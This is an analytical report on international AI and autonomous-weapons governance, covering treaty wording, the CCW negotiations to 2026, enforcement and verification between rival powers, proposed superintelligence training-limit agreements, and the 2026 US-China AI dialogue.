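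If a blocking state refuses a treaty, the other governments should ask for something in exchange for making the agreement non-binding, such as numerical targets or regular reviews. Otherwise, the concession gets them only that state's signature.

### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty that combines binding and non-binding terms. It obliges each party to submit a new national emissions target every five years and report on its progress. But each party chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

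On 12 December 2015, the last day of the talks, the French hosts circulated a final draft of the Paris Agreement. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets to cut emissions, but its sentence on developing countries used "should". In treaties, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" a recommendation. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, told the French that the United States could not join unless "shall" was changed to "should" for developed countries too. A UN official read out the change among a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement soon afterwards.

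The word "should" mattered because of the US Senate. When the Senate approved the UN's climate convention in 1992, its foreign relations committee recorded that any later agreement on binding emission targets would need a separate vote. Using "should" left mostly procedural duties in the Paris text, and President Obama's lawyers argued that he could carry them out under the 1992 convention and existing American law. Obama joined the agreement in September 2016 without asking the Senate. Some members of Congress disputed his right to do so but did not stop him.

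His successors could also act alone. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. Parties could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

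The United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days between its entry into force in November 2016 and that second exit. This figure makes the arrangement look more successful than it was, since for most of Trump's first term the country was a member whose government had said it would not carry out its target. Still, the other parties gave up little to get the American signature. The agreement already let each country set its own target, so "shall" would have obliged developed countries to have a target but not to meet it. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, which had binding targets.

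Negotiators could divide an AI agreement similarly, using "shall" for duties that a president can already carry out, such as reporting on the AI systems that federal agencies use, and "should" for duties that need a new law, such as limits on companies. They should also copy the Paris Agreement's slow exit process, which kept the United States in the agreement for almost all of a hostile president's term.

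### Five mandates in thirteen years

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the treaty's protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

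Parties to the convention accept its protocols one by one, so a state that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could stay out of it. But the convention works by consensus, so that state can also stop the others from adopting the protocol there. It may want to do so even if it would never join, because a treaty signed by its allies could make its weapons harder to defend in public. India has said in the talks that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies.

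Each time the parties could not agree on rules, they agreed on new instructions for further talks:

| Year | What the parties decided |
|---|---|
| 2013 | To hold informal meetings of experts to discuss the questions these weapons raise |
| 2016 | To set up a Group of Governmental Experts, in which diplomats and their advisers represent their governments |
| 2021 | That the group should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
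| 2023 | That it should formulate elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | That it should develop an instrument within two years |

The first two decisions come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a history of the talks, and the wording of the third from the group's own report, GGE on LAWS (2022). (The initials stand for the group's name and for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

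The 2023 mandate, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on a meeting of the convention's parties, required the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and allowed them to propose other measures. They needed consensus on both the elements and their report, which was due at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

An instrument can be anything from a protocol to a declaration. Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft of one, and those opposed could take part without conceding that there would ever be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was careful to leave this open. According to an automatic UN transcript, he told the group in March 2026 that he did not intend to discuss what should happen after its mandate ended and would leave this to the Review Conference.

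The official date of the experts' report is 4 September 2026. That evening the chair suggested that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline while the date stays the same on paper. The closed talks lasted until three in the morning, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a campaigner who attended, published by the South Korean news site *OhmyNews*.

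### What changed between the drafts

The group worked for more than two years on a draft, known as the rolling text, that the chair revised after each round. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report.

The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses stronger verbs for some duties than for others, even though no one has decided whether the text will be binding. The use of weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, "is prohibited". States "shall" refrain from making or acquiring them and "must" investigate incidents that may have broken the law. But states only "should" review whether a new weapon is legal, test it and train the people who use it.

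None of these words created a duty, since the whole text was a list of elements, but they mattered because anyone who later turned the list into a treaty would probably start from them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of that part of the text, because it implied that everything after it was optional (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026).

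The table below compares the December draft with the September report. Its account of the September report relies on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and on statements by the chair, France, the United States and Türkiye.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Kept, with new wording on groups of targets |
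| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", with an added duty to judge what measures are necessary |
| Law that applies | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Commanders should have due regard for it | Removed |
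| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | Human intervention needed for significant changes | Left for later work |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Left for later work |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | "Must" |

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Limiting the applicable law to humanitarian law could matter a great deal outside war, because human rights law governs police forces and humanitarian law generally does not. Removing design and development from the rules means more of them take effect only once a weapon exists, when changing it costs more.

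Human Rights Watch says the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but none of these words appears in the December draft. Acheson reports that observers were already complaining in January that language on three of them had disappeared. Either a later draft restored the words or Human Rights Watch was comparing the final version with a text older than the December draft, so the last week of talks in September doesn't fully explain their absence.

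The group also spent part of that week debating whether "control" should come before "human judgment" in the text. According to OhmyNews, the United States wanted this change, and the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea agreed. Egypt objected that control means little without judgment, and that a state might claim to comply because it had fitted a machine with a safety device. China, Brazil, Pakistan, Ireland and Norway also preferred the original order, which put human judgment first.

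The two nouns stayed in the American order, but Ireland and Norway obtained a new sentence in return. Under that sentence, whatever form a state's control takes, "human beings need to exercise judgement" about the measures that humanitarian law requires, and must carry those measures out. This was probably a good trade for Ireland and Norway, because the new sentence gives commanders specific things to do, such as restricting the area in which a drone may attack, while the order of two nouns conveys little.

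A dispute over the phrase "the specific group of targets" had larger consequences because it affected which weapons the definition covers. If a commander picks the targets, the weapon isn't selecting them and falls outside the definition. The Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that an army could describe a group by its appearance, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, and let the machine find anyone who matched.

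The group kept the wording they disliked, but on 4 September the chair read into the record an interpretation that answers much of Pakistan's objection. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said the phrase means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon determines what belongs in it, the definition still covers the weapon. He added that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed for. A government could ignore this statement more easily than argue against it, because it is the chair's explanation and not part of the wording.

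Within minutes of the change from "should" to "must" on legal reviews, Türkiye's delegate limited what looks like a rare gain for the states that wanted stronger rules. She said that "must" in the report only described the obligations each state already had. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. On Türkiye's interpretation, the stronger word added nothing for a state that had no such duty before.

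Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It was still able to join the consensus because the report left that question open. The experts may not have agreed on much, and a legal commentary on the subject, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

### The dispute over "negotiate"

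In the week after the experts finished, governments met in Geneva to prepare the Review Conference. The experts had recommended that they endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group should continue. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what several governments wanted next.

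| State | Next step it wanted | What it said about legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol | Binding |
| Switzerland | Negotiate from the agreed elements | Binding, but open to a mix of binding and political parts |
| France | Preferably negotiate, but would accept whatever could win consensus | Left open |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support | Left open |
| United States | A mandate of several years, with more meetings and technical subgroups | Left open |
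| India | More time for structured deliberation | Warned against limiting legitimate research |
| Russia | Further discussion in the same group | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions |

Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that had to turn these positions into one mandate. Peru had supported a ban for years, but the consensus rule required a text that Russia would not oppose.

France had changed its position since 2017, when it and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise between a treaty and nothing. In 2026 France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore submitted a working paper that, according to Panama's delegate, pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. By September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, enough to call a conference.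 But a majority could not have adopted a protocol, because the article requires states to adopt one the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus.

Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Halfway through the Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Wider support made refusal more embarrassing, but each opponent still had a veto.

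The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and participants had agreed on "develop" instead. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported this, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which also named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. In English, Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of "elaborating" an instrument. The difference may come from translation, since RTS broadcasts in French.

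"Negotiate" would have implied that governments had decided to reach an agreement. The United States had already voted in December 2025 against a UN resolution that mentioned future negotiations on these weapons. "Develop" and "elaborate" describe almost the same work, arguing over a draft line by line, but governments can do it without having promised to conclude an agreement.

"Elaborate" was hardly a new concession, since the 2021 mandate had used it for "possible measures". Over five years, the experts' task changed from elaborating possible measures to elaborating elements of an instrument, and then the instrument itself. A News reports that under the new mandate they may also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

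The United States had shown in September roughly where a compromise lay, when its delegate said the group would need a mandate of several years and more detailed legal and technical work "to develop an instrument". Its wording indicated that Washington objected less to further work on a text than to promising a treaty. Russia moved further, from holding that the group "should remain a forum for discussions" to accepting that it must produce an instrument, perhaps because it can still block a binding one.

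The conference also lost time to procedural disputes, including Russia's objections over observers. Nakamitsu said afterwards that she was disappointed that these disputes had prevented a review of how states were carrying out the convention. She thought the review especially important when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. It was the second time in a year that procedural problems had curtailed discussion. In 2025 three regional groups could not find anyone to chair the annual meeting, and Uganda's ambassador took the post on the understanding that there would be no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

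A Review Conference is supposed to examine protocols that already bind states, including the ones on mines and incendiary weapons. In November the parties obtained instructions for a possible new agreement but did not check how well they were keeping the existing protocols. Negotiators can easily overlook this loss when they count only the clauses in a final text.

### Was it right to postpone the question?

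Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the mandate a "significant achievement", and Thöni stressed that the parties had agreed to start work on an instrument after more than ten years of discussion. But Nakamitsu acknowledged that the mandate fell short of the goal of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She said only that the possibility of one was "still open; it's not closed".

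The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Going into the final experts' session, it had also asked states to keep the existing elements and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC 2026).

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". She had been less negative about the experts' report in September. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that she called its reaffirmation of human control the decisive point, but accused the United States, Russia and others of gradually diluting the text. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch complained that the conference had not set out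 the steps towards new rules.

These judgments differ mainly because the two officials compared the mandate with a conference that ended without agreement, which was quite possible under the consensus rule, while the Red Cross and the campaigners compared it with what they think civilians need. The officials also had a professional interest in a successful conference, and the campaigners had one in keeping up pressure on governments, so neither assessment should settle the matter.

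Leaving legal force open in 2023 did help keep both sides in the talks. A mandate for a treaty would have lost Russia, and a mandate for a declaration might have lost Austria and others who wanted more. Over 30 days of formal meetings, the parties produced a shared definition of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had long eluded them. Governments can use that definition and the other elements in their own military rules without waiting for a treaty, and India has already proposed that they compare how they are doing so.

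But the states that wanted binding rules still had to make concessions. Opponents of a treaty knew that the elements might become one, so they had good reason to bargain over each line as if it would bind them. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In Raustiala's terms, governments normally accept weaker substance to get a binding text, but in Geneva they accepted it without a decision on whether the text would bind anyone. They may have to make more concessions when that decision comes, because states can demand further cuts in return for accepting legal force.

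In November 2026, the majority probably had no better option than this inside the convention. If it had insisted on the word "negotiate", a single objection could have left the group with no mandate. Its realistic alternative was to take the subject to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, where 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee vote a month earlier.

The new mandate is better as a political result than as a design. It gives the experts a deadline but has no fallback if they disagree about legal force, and the convention's usual rule will require consensus on their recommendation. Türkiye has said that it does not want the work to lead to a binding instrument. Unless its position or Russia's changes, the experts will probably have a longer text after two years but still disagree about its legal force.

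The deadline, two years after the conference, is also awkwardly timed. It falls in November 2028, about two months before the next American president takes office in January 2029. American opposition to UN work on AI seems specific to the present administration, so it might end then. A three-year mandate would have avoided this problem but left Russia's and Türkiye's vetoes in place.

Negotiators who postpone the decision on legal force in another AI agreement could ask for a fallback at the start, while the reluctant states still want something from the talks. For example, the fallback could require the experts to submit their text as both a protocol and a declaration if they cannot agree on a single recommendation. The conference would still need consensus to adopt either version, but the states that had weakened the text because it might bind them would have to say openly whether they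 would accept it as a treaty. If they refused, the others could ask to restore the deleted provisions in the declaration.

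## Making commitments enforceable between rivals

An agreement, whether a treaty or a declaration, works only if someone notices and responds when a state breaks it. Police and courts do this inside a country, but no court can make the United States, China or Russia obey, and all three have defied rulings against them. Negotiators therefore have to give each power its own reasons to comply.

### Why powerful states refuse a judge

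The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can hear a case only if both governments accept its authority. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts it in advance for most disputes. The United States once did too, but in 1984 Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance after the court agreed to hear the case. It lost in 1986 and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China boycotted an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 ruling. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after the court ordered it to stop in March 2022.

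A court is less useful to a strong state than to a weak one, because a strong state can defend its interests without one. A strong state may also have to reveal secrets to prove its innocence. If accused of training a forbidden AI model, for example, it might have to show judges how it had used its data centres. Lawsuits between states also usually take years, while a training run takes months.

For similar reasons, powerful states limit what inspectors can do. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of another, which the inspected state has no right to refuse. But the 1998 US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

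### What happens when the Security Council decides

Several weapons treaties leave punishment to the UN Security Council. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. If its board of 35 governments finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, the board reports the state to the Council. The board votes by majority, so no single government can block a finding. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can also bring grave cases to the Council. Any permanent member of the Council can then protect the accused state with a veto.

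| Accused | Finding | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, nuclear | The IAEA board reported it in 1993 | Asked it to cooperate, and imposed broad sanctions only after its first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, nuclear | The IAEA board reported it in 2006 | Imposed sanctions that year, with Russian and Chinese votes |
| Syria, nuclear | The IAEA board reported it in 2011 for building a secret reactor | Nothing |
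| Syria, chemical | A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for several attacks in 2016 and 2017 | Russia and China vetoed sanctions, and Russia vetoed the team's renewal |

The strength of the evidence doesn't explain these differences very well. The investigators in Syria had named the perpetrator of particular attacks, while much about Iran's intentions was in dispute in 2006. But Russia was Syria's ally, whereas neither Russia nor China was willing to protect Iran from all sanctions. Protection can also come after sanctions are adopted. In 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the mandate of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea, even though it had voted for those sanctions.

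None of the states accused in the table was a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five permanent members as nuclear powers and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, so the nuclear system was never meant to judge them. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind two of them, the United States and China.

One way governments have gotten around the veto is to act through a body where no state has one. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The staff did so in 2020, and the members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year. Russia could not block the finding that Syria had used nerve gas, though the penalty was mild.

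The other method reversed the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed their legality. A similar clause could deter smaller states from breaking an AI agreement, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept one that applies to themselves.

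### What can replace a court

The oldest substitute for a court is reciprocal suspension, in which each side keeps its promise only as long as the other does. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or end it. The trade truce between the United States and China works in much the same way, without a judge. Under the truce, China suspended its ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. When Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

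Retaliation suits tariffs because a government can raise them a little. A limit on AI training is harder to suspend in part. If China exceeded the limit and the United States responded by lifting its own, both would be back in the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty broke down this way. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, both sides suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it ended that August. Negotiators should give each side something smaller to withdraw first, such as chip licences or shared test results.

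Each side also needs to know when to suspend, and powerful states trust their own intelligence most. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on spy satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

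Agreed inspections can show whether a rival is keeping its commitments. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Each side accepted this because the other had to accept it too. But a right to inspect is less useful if no government dares to use it. No government is known to have requested a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even of a country it openly accused of cheating.

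A council in which the major powers hold vetoes gives them a place to raise suspicions privately before they suspend any commitments, although it can't find any of them in violation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission for this purpose in 1972.

Finke also describes proposals for a technical substitute. Signatories would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt a rival's development by withholding its key. Finke's own design assumes that no such system exists. Governments would probably be reluctant to build one, because a rival could use it during a crisis to shut down chips that may also run a country's hospitals and parts of its military.

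An exit clause makes it easier for a state to leave openly instead of cheating in secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but the notice did at least warn other governments that a bomb might follow.

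### When cheating doesn't pay

A government deciding whether to cheat can compare what it expects from each choice. Let C be its payoff from complying, T its payoff from cheating undetected, and R its payoff if the other side detects the cheating and the race resumes. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − q)T + qR on average. The government complies if C is at least that large, which means

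q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

Suppose C is 10, T is 16 and R is 2. The chance of detection must then be at least 6/14, or about 0.43. If the government fears that a renewed race could end in catastrophe, R might fall to −10, which would lower the required chance to 6/26, or about 0.23.

Fear can therefore reduce the need for inspections. Finke makes a similar argument from history, that governments accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive because they considered the risk of nuclear war unacceptable. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

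Since q is the chance of detection over the whole violation, inspectors need a higher monthly chance of detecting a faster violation. If a secret training run takes six months, inspectors with a 9 per cent chance of finding it each month have a 0.43 chance of finding it by the end. If it takes two months, they need a chance of about 24 per cent each month to reach the same q.

The formula assumes that the other side always responds to cheating it detects, and does so before the cheater gains anything. It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state and that each government trusts the other to comply. The table shows how much the result changes when one assumption fails and the other numbers stay the same.

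| Change to the original example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| The other side responds to only half the violations it detects | 0.86 |
| Detection comes late, so the cheater keeps some of its gains (R = 8) | 0.75 |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state one time in ten, and the race resumes | 0.49 |
| Secret success would bring a decisive advantage (T = 50) | 0.83 |
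| The government suspects that its rival is cheating, so its own restraint is worth less (C = 5) | 0.79 |

A weak response is the most damaging of these failures. In this example, if the other side responds to fewer than 43 per cent of the violations it detects, a state gains by cheating even when detection is certain, so better inspection cannot solve the problem. Relying on the Security Council carries this risk when the accused state has a veto.

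The effect of fear is also less certain than the example implies. A government that fears losing control of a superintelligent system should also fear its own secret project, which lowers T. If T falls below C, the government will comply even if nobody is watching. But a government that trusts its own engineers and fears only its rival's project may think winning the race is the safest outcome, which raises T. Both kinds of government would tell a negotiator that they were worried about AI, so that statement alone wouldn't show whether fear had lowered or raised T.

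Finally, the formula treats a state as a single decision-maker. A company or military laboratory could break the limit without telling its government, and the government's payoffs would not deter it. Each country therefore needs to police its own developers, and the agreement should specify how each side will treat violations that the other reports in its own country.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

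The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies mainly on a high chance of detection. It would ban large training runs for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades.

The draft makes several concessions to the United States and China. The two countries would govern the agreement as the only members of its executive council, so neither could be outvoted. Each could verify the other's compliance through its own intelligence agencies as well as the agreement's technical body. Their companies could keep running existing AI models. The two countries would also lead a coalition that controls chip exports to other countries, imposes sanctions and, if necessary, disrupts a dangerous project elsewhere.

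In return, the two governments would have to find the AI chips on their territory and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed reliable devices for remote monitoring. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would enforce this ban by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would stop anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two publicly available models that used roughly four and five times that amount, respectively.

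Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. By rough arithmetic, 16 chips running at half their rated speed would need two to four years to perform 10^24 operations, so secretly training a frontier model on them would be impractical. They would need only one to two weeks to perform 10^22, the level at which a run requires approval. The limit on chips would therefore help enforce the ban on large runs much more than the approval rule for smaller ones.

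Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to mean forgoing some benefits of AI, ending the American lead, hurting companies and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information. Any of these could lead the United States to refuse. The ban on research could also face challenges in American courts, which often treat publishing as protected speech. And the United States would have to let inspectors who answer partly to China work beside its most valuable computers.

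China has different reasons to refuse. It would have to reveal how many chips it has, including smuggled ones, and let others track what Huawei makes. The freeze would also preserve part of the American advantage, because the country with more chips could run many more copies of existing models. Beijing might ask for a limit on total computing power or a share of American capacity, but the draft's summary includes no such offer specifically for China.

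The draft is weakest when the United States or China cheats. Its sanctions and export controls could work against a smaller country, but the council cannot rule against either of these two powers without that country's consent. The other power would have to rely on its own intelligence and response. Good inspections make that response more credible, though, because the injured government could show other countries what it had found.

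Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages. In an early stage, the two countries could test whether they can agree on how to define and count AI chips before either has to stop anything.

### Agreeing on how a limit ends

In a July 2026 paper, Finke assumes a similar limit on training but considers when it should end. A government may hesitate to accept a limit if it sees no way out. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a single state may leave.

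A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could use the last years of the limit to prepare for a race, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but its members might weigh risks differently from the governments that appointed them. They might, for example, worry more about extinction than unemployment, and a government could then be bound by a limit it no longer supported.

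Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would last for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions under which states could safely raise the limit afterwards. A state could still withdraw if extraordinary events occurred.

Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have time to respond. Four months is a short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

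The agreement protects members from outsiders better than from one another. A limit on training alone would not stop China or the United States from building huge data centres to run existing models. Either could prepare the buildings, chips and data first, give notice, and start a giant training run four months later. Unless the agreement also monitored large data centres, the other side would learn of the plan only when it received the notice. A longer notice period for members with large data centres would be safer but would also make signing less attractive.

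Finke concedes more to national sovereignty than Scher and colleagues do. Finke ranks sovereignty above verifiability, arguing that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Finke also assumes that reputation is the main reason a great power would comply. In the formula, an easy exit raises C, because a state that complies can still change its mind. But reputation lowers R only if others discover the cheating, and the damage may seem small to a government that believes it is about to win the race.

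The two powers would have to accept the limit and give the new organisation influence over when to raise it. Washington might refuse because the organisation could keep the limit in place after American officials decided that the danger had passed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An organisation that decides when American companies may train larger models is close to the global governance he warned against.

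China might object to the membership. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China would sign, which would make China one of 33 parties. China would have almost no influence if the new organisation decided by majority, while a consensus rule would let either power keep the limit in place forever.

Scher and colleagues' design includes the inspections that Finke's mostly leaves out, but it lacks Finke's way of ending the limit, which a government could explain to its voters. A serious draft agreement would probably need both, and the inspections would have to come first, since no government can safely promise its rival an easy exit from a limit it cannot monitor.

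### What Washington and Beijing accepted in 2026

The two governments' agreements so far fall far short of either design. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, American officials described an understanding on human control of military decisions.

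The U.S. and Chinese governments' accounts of the September summit are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its list of outcomes, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

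| Commitment | American version | Chinese version | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI", next meeting "by November 2026" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI", next meeting "in November 2026" | Whether officials meet |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" | Whether the governments announce that it is working |
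| Human control of military decisions | Described by the treasury secretary in an interview | Xi's general remark that AI must stay under human control | Nothing |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless for a dialogue, but it could matter in a binding text, because a government might argue that an ordinary AI system was not a superintelligence and so fell outside the rules.

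The US and China also describe the purpose of their AI dialogue differently. Kratsios wanted to keep it away from global governance. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and in the same answer asked for the UN to have a central role. Both governments could accept the dialogue because it commits neither to the other's view.

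Treasury Secretary Bessent set out a more practical agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He had also said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither country has promised to reveal test results, but if officials compare testing methods, each side will learn something about how the other measures danger, which it would need to know before negotiating a limit.

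The incident channel could be the most useful of the three commitments, but it is also the least explained. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House text doesn't define an incident, as Stan notes, and neither does the Chinese one. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

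The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. An American company's agents attacked another American company, and the same agents could have reached computers in China. Neither text indicates whether the United States would have had to warn China, how soon, or in how much detail. A government could therefore stay silent after such an incident without breaking a commitment, so the other side would have nothing to verify.

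Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement that created the hotline specified the equipment and the cable route. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. An AI channel needs a similar list of triggers. It also needs both sides to be willing to answer. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The September outcomes include a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could help with this if they finish it.

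The understanding on military decisions is the hardest to define precisely because Bessent described it in several ways. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

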